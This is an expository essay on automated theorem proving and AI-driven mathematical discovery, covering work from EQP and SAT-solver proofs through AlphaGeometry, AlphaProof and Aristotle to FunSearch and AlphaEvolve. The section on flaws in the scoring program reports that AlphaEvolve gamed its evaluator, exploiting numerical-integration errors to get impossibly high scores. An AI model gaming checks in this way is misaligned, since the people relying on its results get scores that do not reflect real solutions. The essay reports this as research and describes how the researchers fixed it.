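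Both problems can be stated in a few lines and put into a form in which a program can list the possible steps. The Robbins problem needs three equations and no other theory. The triples problem needed only a finite check at each limit, and its encoding can be explained in a paragraph. Other problems need cleverer reductions. Dean and Naibo mention two that SAT solvers have settled, Keller's conjecture and a question about colouring an infinite square grid, and point out that the more sophisticated encodings often required people and machines to divide the work. When a problem does not look finite, as with the infinite grid, people may contribute most of the mathematical insight.

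Many famous problems resist this treatment because checking numbers one by one can't prove them. A computer can confirm a true claim of the form "some number has this checkable property" by trying 0, 1, 2 and so on. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Checking could refute it but never prove it, because there is always another number to try. The twin prime conjecture says that beyond every number there are two primes that differ by 2. Checking can't settle it either way, since finding more pairs doesn't prove there are infinitely many and a long gap doesn't prove they have run out. The Riemann hypothesis has an equivalent form of the same type as Goldbach's conjecture.

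Dean and Naibo use this difference in logical form to separate the machine successes from the significant open questions. But the Robbins conjecture is also a claim about every case, including infinitely large ones. It became a "there is" claim only when people asked whether there is a derivation from the three equations, and every provable statement can be recast in that way. Dean and Naibo acknowledge this but reply that truth may not be the same as provability, and that automated provers would struggle with more complex statements. The first point matters little in practice, since mathematicians settle a question by proving or refuting it, even if truth and provability differ. The second is about how much computation the search takes, so logical form is at best a rough sign of difficulty.

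Proof by induction helps explain why the computation required rises. To prove something for every whole number, you show that it holds for 1 and that whenever it holds for n it also holds for n + 1. Suppose the claim is that the sum of the first n odd numbers is always a perfect square (1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9). Knowing only that the sum for n is some square doesn't help, because adding the next odd number to an arbitrary square need not give another. If you prove the stronger claim that the sum is exactly n², the step is easy, since n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)². Somebody has to think of the stronger claim. Matching the formulas already present, as EQP did, may not produce it, and Dean and Naibo note that there is no general way to calculate in advance how complicated such a claim may have to be. The search becomes open-ended at this point, which comes up constantly in proofs about all whole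 numbers.

### Dean and Naibo's argument

Dean and Naibo argue that proof discovery will stay difficult for computers for essentially the same reason that it is difficult for people. Their argument, which updates one that the computer scientist Michael Rabin made in 1974, has three premises:

1. Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics, and its difficulty is accurately measured by the difficulty of a general task, which is to decide, for any given statement, whether it follows from the axioms.
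2. For most relevant systems of axioms, computability and complexity theory put this task among the very hard ones.
3. Tasks that are hard in this sense are inherently difficult to carry out, case after case, on any computer that people can build.

They conclude that artificial intelligence will not substantially reduce the difficulty of settling open questions.

The second premise rests on theorems. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm decides, for every statement, whether it follows from a given set of axioms. Presburger arithmetic, a weaker system that deals with whole numbers and addition but not multiplication, does have a decision procedure. But Rabin and Michael Fischer proved that for some statements of length n, every such procedure needs more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps, where c is a fixed constant. If c were 1, for example, the bound for n = 10 would be 2^1,024,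 or about 10^308 steps. Even for propositional logic, every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

Dean and Naibo also explain why successes such as protein folding should not make anyone more optimistic. Deciding provability is "complete" for its class, so a method for it would also solve every other problem in the class, including some that provably have no solution. Protein folding presumably lacks this property. They add that the parallel hardware behind machine learning does not help, because any real chip does only a fixed amount of work at once.

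They treat the Robbins case as an exception consistent with their argument. In their account, EQP used a refined form of brute force, generating candidates and testing them. It went through far more steps than any person could survey, in an order determined by general settings rather than facts about Boolean algebra. If the conjecture had been false, the search could have run forever without revealing it. They say much the same about the triples proof and about a search for large finite sets in which a language model proposed programs. By contrast, they argue, significant questions have historically been solved by methods such as analogy, ideas from unrelated fields or new abstract theories. They cite Évariste Galois, who introduced groups of permutations to show that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree.

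### Worst cases and chosen problems

The first premise is the weak point. The theorems show that any procedure required to answer every question will fail on some, without identifying which ones. Mathematicians need answers to a few thousand particular questions, and a system could solve most of those while failing on countless statements nobody cares about without violating any theorem.

Satisfiability is a standard example of a problem that is intractable in the worst case, and a worst-case estimate for the 3,745 variables in the triples proof would be about 2^3,745 steps. The proof took four years of processor time, which is about 2^60 operations at ten billion a second. This particular formula had enough structure for a solver to exploit, but neither the worst-case theorem nor any general theory of SAT solvers had predicted that it would.

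Dean and Naibo acknowledge this difficulty and call it "of considerable import". They compare it with testing whether numbers are prime, where a faster test exists for numbers one less than a power of 2. The questions mathematicians choose might similarly be easier than the average statement, because people tend to pose questions that connect with existing theory, which gives a prover something to work with. They might also be harder, because the obvious methods have already failed on questions that stay open for a century. Dean and Naibo know of no systematic theory of how hard such "naturally occurring" questions are. In a later blog post, *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)*, they say only that the general task approximates the difficulty of finding proofs, whereas their paper said it measures that difficulty accurately. The weaker premise is easier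 to defend but gives less support to the conclusion.

A reader of the post who described himself as a logician accepted the theorems but saw no reason why they should stop machines from finding proofs much faster than people do, since a person looking for an idea is also doing a kind of search. This seems right. If the limits apply to every physical system that computes, they presumably apply to brains, which have solved many open problems. The argument also can't show that hard mathematics requires general ability, because the worst-case theorems limit a general reasoner exactly as they limit EQP, and so can't explain why one would succeed where the other fails. Dean and Naibo's historical remark about analogy and new theories is more relevant because it identifies abilities that EQP lacked, though it shows how people have solved problems, not that there is no other way.

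Dean and Naibo's conclusion can also be tested more directly. They conceded in their summary that nothing in principle rules out an automated proof of a problem as prominent as the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of seven that includes the Riemann hypothesis. They expected instead a partial success that would turn out, on reflection, to be brute force applied to a statement of simple form. OpenAI's results of autumn 2026 and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge announced that November cast doubt on this expectation. By Dean and Naibo's own classification the hypothesis is not of simple form, so what is left of their prediction depends on whether the search was brute force. They already apply that label to a search in which a language model made the proposals. If it covers every system that generates candidates and tests them, it would cover much of human mathematics too.

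## AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof

EQP and the SAT solvers proved theorems by working out the consequences of formulas that people gave them. Many proofs also need something that those formulas do not suggest. In school geometry, for example, a proof often requires adding a point or a line to the figure. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind program in which a small neural network proposes the extra points and a symbolic engine works out the rest of the proof. Its companion AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's method to proofs in Lean. In 2024 the two programs together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

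### How AlphaGeometry finds a proof

The deduction engine starts from the facts stated in a problem and applies fixed rules of the form "if X, then Y" until no new facts appear. It also does algebra, writing equal angles as equations between the directions of lines and equal ratios as equations between the logarithms of lengths. These equations all have the form a − b = c − d, so the engine can solve them by elimination. For example, a − b = b − c means that a + c = 2b, and d − c = a − d means that a + c = 2d, so b = d. The engine usually finishes in seconds or minutes.

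The engine cannot add a point to the figure. Trinh and colleagues gave it a triangle ABC with AB = AC and the task of proving that the angles at B and C are equal. It deduced all it could without reaching the goal. The language model then proposed a new point D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD are congruent because AB = AC, BD = DC and they share the side AD, so the angles at B and C are equal. If one point is not enough, the model proposes another and the engine runs again. On hard problems the program follows up to 512 different sets of added points at once, for up to 16 rounds.

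The model learned to choose points without any human proofs. A program generated nearly a billion random figures, ran the engine on them, and traced each deduced fact back to the points that its proof used. For example, in a triangle ABC whose altitudes BD and CE cross at H, the engine deduces that AH is perpendicular to BC. That statement involves only A, B, C and H, but the proof also uses D and E, so the program moved D and E from the problem into the solution to teach the model to add them itself. After removing duplicates, Trinh and colleagues had 100 million theorems, about nine million of them with added points. The model was trained only on this geometry data and has 151 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model, and a vocabulary of 757 symbols.

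### How much Olympiad geometry needs

Trinh and colleagues tested AlphaGeometry on 30 Olympiad problems from 2000 onwards, after translating them into the engine's language. It solved 25, and they estimated that an average gold medallist would solve 25.9.

Other researchers have tried different ways of helping a deduction engine on the same problems. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) uses an algebraic technique from before the era of neural networks, which turns a figure into polynomial equations. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) presents HAGeo, a program that uses rules of thumb to choose extra points to add to a figure. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepMind's successor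 to AlphaGeometry, which is built around larger models.

| Method | Source of the extra points | Solved (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs | GPT-4 | 0 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | None | 14 |
| Engine with GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with human heuristics | Rules that people wrote | 18 |
| Engine with Wu's method | None | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | Small model trained on geometry | 25 |
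| HAGeo, random version | Chance | 25 |
| HAGeo | Rules of thumb | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | Several larger models | 30 |

GPT-4, OpenAI's general-purpose model of 2023, added one problem to the number the engine solved, while the small geometry model added eleven. General-purpose models have improved greatly since then, so this comparison is weak evidence of what they can do now. But it shows that a system could come close to a gold medallist on these problems without knowledge outside geometry.

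HAGeo's random version suggests that a system may not need a trained model to guide it. The comparison is imperfect because HAGeo and AlphaGeometry may differ in other ways, such as the speed of their engines. Still, if random points and fast deduction can solve 25 of the 30 problems, much of people's difficulty with Olympiad geometry comes from how few constructions a person can try.

AlphaGeometry's search is closer to chess than to open-ended search. At each step, the language offers a fixed set of constructions on a finite number of existing points, so the program could list its next moves, apart from constructions that take an arbitrary number, such as an angle of a given size. Trinh and colleagues describe the choice of extra points as a source of infinite branching, which is true of the search as a whole because there is no limit to how many points the program may add.

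People also decide which problems the program can attempt, because they design the language in which problems are stated. The original language covered 66 per cent of the Olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. Chervonyi and colleagues raised this to 88 per cent by adding, among other things, statements about moving points. The language still cannot express inequalities, non-linear equations or figures with an arbitrary number of points. AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of the 50 problems in the full set, compared with 40.9 for an average gold medallist and 16 for its engine alone.

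The work on AlphaGeometry 2 also tested whether starting from a broader model helps. Chervonyi and colleagues trained some of its models from scratch on machine-generated geometry data, and started others from versions of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model family, that had already been trained on mathematics in ordinary language. The two kinds performed similarly, though they learned slightly different skills and solved more problems when combined.

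### AlphaProof and the moves of a proof

Geometry was convenient because AlphaGeometry's engine could derive most of the proof steps. For algebra and number theory, DeepMind used Lean, where people usually build proofs with tactics, which are short commands that change what remains to be proved. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which treats proving as a one-player game. The position consists of the current assumptions and goals, and each tactic is a move that loses one point, so shorter proofs score better.

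AlphaProof uses a network with three billion parameters to suggest tactics from the current proof state and estimate how many steps remain. A tree search then tries the tactics in Lean. If a tactic splits a goal into several, the search first works on the one estimated to be hardest.

AlphaZero chose from a fixed list of 4,672 chess moves, whereas AlphaProof writes its moves as text and can therefore introduce new mathematical objects. Hubert and colleagues give the example of a tactic that defines p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. This p must be larger than n, because otherwise it would divide both n! and n! + 1, and therefore their difference, 1. The tactic is the decisive step in a variant of Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. Nobody had to list it in advance, but the idea is so famous that it was probably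 in the network's training data.

AlphaZero started from random settings, but AlphaProof's network first trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of computer code and mathematical text, and then on about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library. The reinforcement learning that followed required many problems, because mathematics has no single starting position as chess does. Hubert and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini to translate about a million problems into Lean, with multiple versions of each, which produced about 80 million statements. Many translations were wrong, but even a wrong translation is a definite statement that the network can try to prove or disprove. Lean checked each attempt, and the network learned from the successes. This stage would have taken one of Google's AI chips about 80,000 days, and was spread over thousands of chips.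 The translation took even more computation.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trains again after it is given the problem. Gemini and a simpler program generate hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, including special cases, generalisations and possible lemmas. A copy of the network then trains on the variants and the original problem. The variants partly replace self-play, which generated AlphaZero's training data.

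Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on 258 past Olympiad problems outside geometry. With two minutes on one chip per problem, it solved 33.2 per cent. Twelve hours of search raised this to 43.7 per cent, and training on variants of each problem, at an average of 500 chip-days per problem, raised it to 58.3 per cent. The final rate was 75.7 per cent in number theory but only 20.3 per cent in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangements. The gap may be partly due to translation, since Gemini's translator succeeded on a third of a sample of Olympiad combinatorics problems and four fifths of those in algebra.

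### The 2024 Olympiad

The Olympiad sets six problems, each worth seven points. In 2024 experts translated the five problems outside geometry into Lean by hand, though they failed to translate one of the combinatorics problems on their first day of trying. AlphaProof proved three of the five, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Neither program solved either of the two combinatorics problems. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers gave the four solutions full marks, for a combined score of 28 out of 42, one point short of gold. AlphaProof needed two to three days of training on variants for each of its three solutions, whereas contestants have four and a half hours for three problems.

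Several problems require an answer, such as a description of all the numbers with some property, as well as a proof. Gemini also produced 500 candidate answers for each of these problems, and the correct one was always among them. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each candidate. It eliminated 99 per cent of the wrong answers for one problem and 98 per cent for another, but only 7 per cent for the hardest.

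AlphaProof was therefore a narrow prover, with a general-purpose model supplying its practice problems, guesses and variants. Hubert and colleagues are cautious about what it could do beyond contests. They note that competition problems use a known, fixed library of mathematical concepts, while research also requires extending that library. They regard the move from solving problems to building theories as particularly challenging.

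### The same problems in 2025

The 2025 Olympiad allowed a more direct comparison, because both kinds of system attempted the same six problems. *Aristotle* (Harmonic, 2025) and *Seed-Prover* (ByteDance, 2025) describe provers that wrote proofs in Lean and handled geometry with separate programs. Models from OpenAI and Google wrote proofs in ordinary language for human judges. All four systems solved five problems and failed on the sixth, which was widely considered the hardest.

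Aristotle combines a search like AlphaProof's with reasoning in ordinary language. A language model drafts an informal proof, divides it into lemmas and translates their statements into Lean, where the search tries to prove them. If the theorem remains unproved, the model revises the list based on which lemmas failed. For the fourth problem, one draft confused sequences that always decrease with sequences that decrease at some point. Aristotle corrected the mistake while translating the draft into Lean and kept the main idea.

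For the third problem, about functions f on the positive whole numbers with a certain divisibility property, Aristotle defined the set of primes p for which f(p) is greater than 1. The question does not mention this set, but several lemmas in the proof use it. The Harmonic team compares this to how a human mathematician works. Defining the set is a small-scale example of building an abstraction, since the set makes this problem easier but probably no others.

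Seed-Prover explores more before attempting the main proof. On the hardest problems, it first generates about 5,000 conjectures about the objects in the question, such as that a function never takes the same value twice. It tries to prove or disprove each one and uses the proved ones to propose more. After days of work, it has several thousand proved facts and selects a few hundred to use in the main proof. The facts that were hardest to prove were often crucial. Much of the apparent long-horizon planning is done by the scaffold, which stores and scores the facts and controls when the system returns to the main problem.

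The tie shows that a system not built for mathematics can reach this level, which few people could have said in 2024. It does not show that the two approaches are equally good, because five problems are a small sample, the four systems did not have equal computing power, and they received different kinds of human help. Harmonic's staff translated the problems into Lean by hand, and ByteDance's geometry program solved its problem in two seconds once it had a human formulation. The models from OpenAI and Google did not write in Lean, but people had to check their proofs line by line.

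### What "general-purpose" means

When OpenAI announced its result in July 2025, its researcher Alexander Wei credited advances in general-purpose reinforcement learning and in letting a model compute for longer before it answers, and wrote that the company had not used a narrow, task-specific method. OpenAI published the proofs but no technical paper on the model. It did not disclose the model's size, how much of its training was mathematical, how much computing power it used at the contest, or how it chose which attempts to submit. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the result came from training on similar problems.

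Google's entry shows that being general-purpose is a matter of degree. *Aristotle* describes the entry as an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think that Google had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning, so a general-purpose model received specialized training in its last stage.

*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI work on formal mathematics, sorts systems into overlapping categories, such as general-purpose and mathematics-specialised, by their training and role "rather than presumed capability". The difference between training and capability matters for the practical reading, because a model trained on mathematics, law and biology may excel only at mathematics. An Olympiad medal would not show that the model is good at law or biology; only testing it in those fields could.

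The word "prover" can mislead too, since most recent provers contain a large language model:

| System | What proposes the steps | Role of a broader language model |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | Small model trained only on machine-made geometry | None |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | Several models trained on machine-made geometry | Some started as Gemini models for mathematics |
| AlphaProof | Three-billion-parameter network trained on code and mathematics | Gemini translated problems, guessed answers and wrote variants |
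| Aristotle | Model with over 200 billion parameters, trained further in Lean | A pretrained language model was the starting point |

Aristotle's success is therefore only weak evidence that narrow competence is enough. Harmonic trained it for formal mathematics, but the model had already learned a great deal from other text, and nobody has published a comparison with a version of the prover that lacked that earlier training.

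### Open problems since 2025

Provers have since settled some open problems, though mostly modest ones. The best-known early case involved one of the hundreds of questions left by Paul Erdős, a prolific 20th-century mathematician. In November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave Aristotle problem 124 from a public list of these questions, and within hours it returned a proof in Lean. Tao explained afterwards that Erdős had left out a key condition in two of the three papers where he stated the problem. Without that condition the claim follows from a known result, and Aristotle had proved this weaker version. The proof was correct and nobody had noticed it before, but it did not settle the question Erdős presumably meant. Jiang and colleagues warn of this risk, and add that a checked proof is not necessarily a new contribution.

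In January 2026 Aristotle contributed to a stronger result on another Erdős problem, number 728. That time, OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.2 supplied the argument and Aristotle translated it into Lean, so the general-purpose model deserves at least as much credit as the prover.

Aristotle did more of the work in *Positivity and negativity for h-bases for n* (2026), whose topic goes back to the 1930s. A set of whole numbers is an h-basis for n if every number from 0 to n is a sum of h members of the set, with repeats allowed. For example, {0, 1, 3, 4} is a 2-basis for 8, since 2 = 1 + 1, 5 = 1 + 4, 6 = 3 + 3, 7 = 3 + 4 and 8 = 4 + 4. The paper compares two functions that describe how far such sets can reach. Two of its authors, one of whom works at Harmonic, used Aristotle, which found the first proofs and checked them in Lean autonomously. A third author studied these proofs, asked Aristotle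 to clarify its reasoning, and wrote new ones that use some of its methods. This is good evidence that the proofs contained ideas a mathematician could use, but weaker evidence about hard problems, because the paper's account of the AI's role does not suggest that many people had tried and failed to prove these results.

The strongest evidence for the narrow view would be a system trained only on mathematics that proved a hard open theorem. AlphaProof's network comes fairly close to being trained only on mathematics, although Gemini supplied its training material. But the results that Hubert and colleagues report are on competition problems, which people had already solved.

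Systems narrower than AlphaProof have produced research-level results on a different kind of question. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) describes AlphaTensor, a 2022 DeepMind program that adapts AlphaZero to search for ways to multiply matrices (rectangular grids of numbers). Each move adds one multiplication to a recipe, and the reward is higher for shorter recipes. AlphaTensor found recipes shorter than the best human ones. Other programs used reinforcement learning to build graphs (networks of points joined by edges) and found counterexamples to several conjectures. Their reward measures how badly a graph violates the inequality that a conjecture asserts.

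These programs count against the strict reading, as EQP and the SAT solvers did, because none of them can do anything outside its one task. They also share the features that made chess tractable. Their designers listed the moves, and every finished attempt gets a score, so the program can learn from a graph that is nearly a counterexample to a conjecture.

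## AlphaEvolve

DeepMind presented FunSearch in December 2023 and its successor, AlphaEvolve, in May 2025. Both score every attempt, as AlphaTensor does, but replace its purpose-built game-playing agent with a language model that edits code. A person writes a program that scores candidate solutions, and the model proposes changes to the code that produces them. The system keeps the best versions of that code and changes them again.

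### The loop

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, short for "searching in the function space". The user writes an evaluator and a starting program. Most of the starting program is usually a fixed skeleton, and the model rewrites only one short function inside it. The search then repeats four steps:

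1. The scaffold picks one of several separate collections of programs, called islands, and takes two programs from it, favouring high scores and short code.
2. It lists the two in order of score, as versions 0 and 1 of the function, and adds an empty version 2.
3. The language model fills in version 2.
4. The evaluator runs the skeleton with the new function. It discards programs that crash, run too long or give invalid answers, and stores the others with their scores.

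Every four hours, the scaffold empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each of them with a good program from a surviving island. This keeps the search from getting stuck on a mediocre program that small changes can't improve.

To favor high scores, the search groups programs with identical scores on every test input into clusters and chooses a cluster with score s with probability proportional to exp(s/T). The temperature T falls as programs accumulate and periodically jumps back up. At T = 10, a cluster that scores 500 is e² ≈ 7 times as likely to be chosen as one that scores 480, and at T = 5 it is e⁴ ≈ 55 times as likely. The search improves the stock of programs but does not train the language model.

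### A cap set of size 512

A cap set in dimension n is a collection of lists of n numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. In dimension 2, for example, a cap set cannot contain 00, 01 and 02 together, because their totals are 0 and 3. But 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set, since three 0s and 1s add up to a multiple of 3 only if they are all equal. Mathematicians know the largest possible size of a cap set only up to dimension 6. In dimension 8 there are 3⁸ = 6,561 lists, and a brute-force search would face around 3^1,600 possibilities.

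The skeleton for this problem gives every list a priority, then repeatedly adds the highest-priority list that does not complete a forbidden triple. The model only had to write the priority function. The starting function gave every list the same priority. If ties go to the list that comes first in dictionary order, the program ends up with exactly the lists that contain no 2. For example, it adds 10 and 11 before it reaches 12, then has to skip 12 because the three lists add up to 3 in each position. Every other list with a 2 is excluded in the same way, by the two earlier lists made by replacing its 2s with 0s and with 1s. In dimension 8, this leaves 2⁸ = 256 lists.

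FunSearch's best function led to a cap set of 512 lists, larger than any previously known in that dimension. The priority the function gives a list depends partly on whether the same number appears in mirrored positions, such as first and last. The cap set is easy to check, because 512 lists make only about 22 million triples. Finding it was much harder, and only 4 of 140 runs succeeded. The previous record came from combining smaller cap sets in a complicated way, but nobody gave FunSearch any such method.

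Researchers disagree about what the language model contributed. Chen and Jiang credit its ability to connect fields such as discrete mathematics and information theory. Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe that it used little context about the problem and mainly supplied varied, valid programs "with occasionally interesting ideas". Their account is more convincing, because their results depended little on which model they used, provided it had been trained on enough code.

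People made the larger conceptual contribution in the next step, on how fast cap sets grow. For large n, the biggest cap set has roughly Cⁿ lists, where C is a constant. The new set shows only that C is at least 512^(1/8) ≈ 2.18, and an indirect method had already given a lower bound of 2.2180. FunSearch, applied to that method, raised the bound to 2.2184. The researchers read the winning program and noticed that it treated the twelve positions as four groups of three, with a symmetry within each group. They then searched only for symmetric solutions, a much smaller space, and raised the bound to 2.2202. C is still known only to lie between 2.2202 and 2.756, so Chen and Jiang are wrong to say that FunSearch solved the cap set problem.

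### From functions to whole programs

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a larger version of FunSearch's loop. FunSearch changed 10 to 20 lines of Python and needed millions of proposals, while AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines in any programming language and needs thousands. It uses stronger models (two versions of Gemini 2.0), and its prompts can include equations, earlier results and whole papers.

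AlphaEvolve's main innovation for mathematics is to evolve programs that search for an object rather than programs that construct it directly. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best object so far, and is scored on what it finds. One slow call to the language model can therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates. The winning programs often form a sequence, with broad searches early and fine adjustments later. This sequence needs no long-horizon planning, even though it looks planned, because at each stage the loop keeps whatever improves the current best.

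AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices. The schoolbook method uses 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice gives 7 × 7 = 49 for 4 × 4 matrices. AlphaEvolve found a method that uses 48 for matrices of complex numbers, after making fifteen successive changes to a standard optimisation program. According to Google DeepMind (2025), AlphaTensor, a system built for the task, had improved on Strassen for this size only in binary arithmetic. A general model run in a loop thus outdid a specialised system, though it came later and started from an algorithm that people supplied.

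### The trial on 67 problems

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75 per cent of them and improved on it in about 20 per cent. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial on 67 problems, some of them already solved. The system rediscovered the best known solutions in most cases and improved on them in several, but the paper gives no percentages. The trial was not independent, since Adam Zsolt Wagner worked on both it and AlphaEvolve, and his co-authors Tao and Gómez-Serrano had suggested many of the earlier problems. But the paper also reports the failures, including those on problems the team attempted only briefly.

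The table shows four of the improvements. The kissing number is the largest number of non-overlapping balls that can touch another ball of the same size. A difference basis is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. Its score is its size squared, divided by n. For example, {0, 1, 4, 6} works for n = 6 and scores 4²/6 ≈ 2.67. The autocorrelation problems concern the overlap between a curve and its mirror image as one slides across the other.

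| Problem | Best construction before | AlphaEvolve | Proven limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 592 | 593 | At most 868 |
| Difference bases (lower is better) | 2.6571 | 2.6390 | At least 2.434 |
| Peak of the overlap (lower is better) | 1.5099 | 1.5032 | At least 1.28 |
| Flatness of the overlap (higher is better) | 0.8892 | 0.961 | At most 1 |

Human advice greatly improved AlphaEvolve's results. On difference bases, it could not beat the record until the researchers showed it code for a known family of sets. They also asked it for small Nikodym sets, which are sets of points in a finite grid that satisfy a condition involving lines. After they hinted that a certain smaller size was possible, without saying how to reach it, AlphaEvolve immediately found much better sets and eventually reached that size. Georgiev and colleagues found that subject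 experts always got much better results than other users.

They also report that setting up a problem took only a few hours on average. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months discovering the constraints and scores that led to valid solutions. Both accounts can be true, because the kissing number comes with an obvious score, while in other problems much of the work is deciding what to measure.

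### Flaws in the scoring program

The loop rewards whatever raises the score, including exploiting errors in the evaluator, which Georgiev and colleagues call a "cheating phenomenon". In the first problem they attempted, AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated integrals numerically. The search always ended with highly irregular functions that exploited the estimates and got impossibly high scores. For example, an evaluator that estimates the area under a curve from its height at 1,000 points can be badly wrong if the curve has spikes between those points. The researchers recommend allowing only step functions with fixed step widths, which worked on similar problems. For another problem, they tried a slower evaluator that used exact fractions instead of rounded decimals.

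A surprising score can also expose a human mistake. For one question about polynomials, the researchers thought they knew exactly which pairs of constants satisfied a certain inequality, and asked AlphaEvolve to confirm this by finding polynomials that ruled out all other pairs. It couldn't rule out some of them. The researchers saw that they had overlooked the condition that the polynomial's roots must add up to zero. Their extreme case needed real roots of equal absolute value, and an odd number of these, such as five roots that are each 1 or −1, cannot add up to zero. People worked out this reason and the corrected inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

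### Constructions and claims about all cases

Scored search requires candidates that a program can score, preferably with a score that improves gradually. In the kissing problem, any two balls of radius 1 whose centres are less than 2 apart add a penalty equal to the shortfall, so a pair 1.9 apart adds 0.1. The search can therefore rank failed arrangements by how close they are to success. Romera-Paredes and colleagues excluded theorem proving from FunSearch's scope because it is unclear how to score an unfinished proof in this way.

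An arrangement of 593 balls proves that the kissing number is at least 593, but proving that it is at most 593 would require an argument about every possible arrangement. None of AlphaEvolve's results in the table changed the proven limit in the last column. AlphaEvolve also searched for counterexamples to several conjectures and found none, which leaves them open.

People can sometimes turn a claim about all cases into a search for one object. The mathematicians Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies proved that any function with certain properties gives an upper limit on how densely balls can fill space, whatever the arrangement. AlphaEvolve searched for such functions and improved on Cohn and Elkies's baselines in higher dimensions, though it set no important new records. Their theorem already supplied the general part of the argument, much as Winker's lemma had given EQP an easier target.

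The researchers also asked AlphaEvolve for programs that work for every size of a problem, and scored them on many sizes at once. In one case it found a general recipe for small Kakeya sets, which are sets that contain a line in every direction. The recipe applies to a three-dimensional grid with p points along each side, where p is a prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, and it slightly refined the best known bound. Gemini Deep Think proved that the recipe works for all such primes, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions the proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof, so people checked it by hand.

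Other developers have since built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) describes more autonomous work, including DeepMind's Aletheia, which produced several papers with minimal human intervention.

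### What broad knowledge adds

AlphaEvolve's language models cover many subjects, but the system uses them only to propose edits and, optionally, to suggest instructions or grade qualities such as simplicity. The evaluator is specific to one problem, and people choose the problem and how to score solutions. The same loop has worked outside mathematics, because people could write evaluators there too. Novikov and colleagues report that it found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7 per cent of the computing capacity in Google's data centres, and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies it to computing on encrypted data.

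Several experiments suggest that the models' knowledge matters. When Novikov and colleagues used only a single small model, or left background information out of the prompts, results on matrix multiplication got worse. Georgiev and colleagues compared an expensive model with a cheap one. On an easy problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls but still beat the published record for a few dollars. On the harder problem of Nikodym sets, it never found the most elaborate constructions. In another test, they told AlphaEvolve only that the score was related to number theory. Its programs came to use the Möbius function, a standard tool in that field, but reached only 0.938, compared with a known bound of 0.9926.

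These results support a middle position, that broad knowledge can narrow a search by suggesting plausible changes in many areas, even if nothing in the system plans ahead and people provide most of the new concepts. The results do not show that such knowledge is necessary. Georgiev and colleagues concede that traditional methods could probably have matched some of the improvements. On the flatness problem, other researchers beat AlphaEvolve's first result with standard optimisation, though a longer AlphaEvolve run then beat theirs. The comparisons were also between larger and smaller general-purpose models, so they cannot show whether a model trained only on code and mathematics would have done as well.

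The kind of problem that suits AlphaEvolve also limits the conclusion. Georgiev and colleagues say it does best when a construction is already within reach of current mathematics but nobody has spent the time to find the right combination of standard ideas. They doubt it is the right tool for problems that need deep new insights, and suggest calling problems it fails to solve "AlphaEvolve-hard".

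## The unit distance conjecture

Refuting the unit distance conjecture, which Erdős posed in 1946, requires an infinite family of point arrangements and a proof that covers all of them, because no single arrangement contradicts it. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models, which it calls general-purpose, had produced both. AlphaEvolve improves a construction by scoring many attempts at it, and scoring alone could not have refuted the conjecture.

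### What Erdős conjectured

The question is how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by picking a distance that occurs unusually often in a grid and then shrinking the grid until that distance is one unit.

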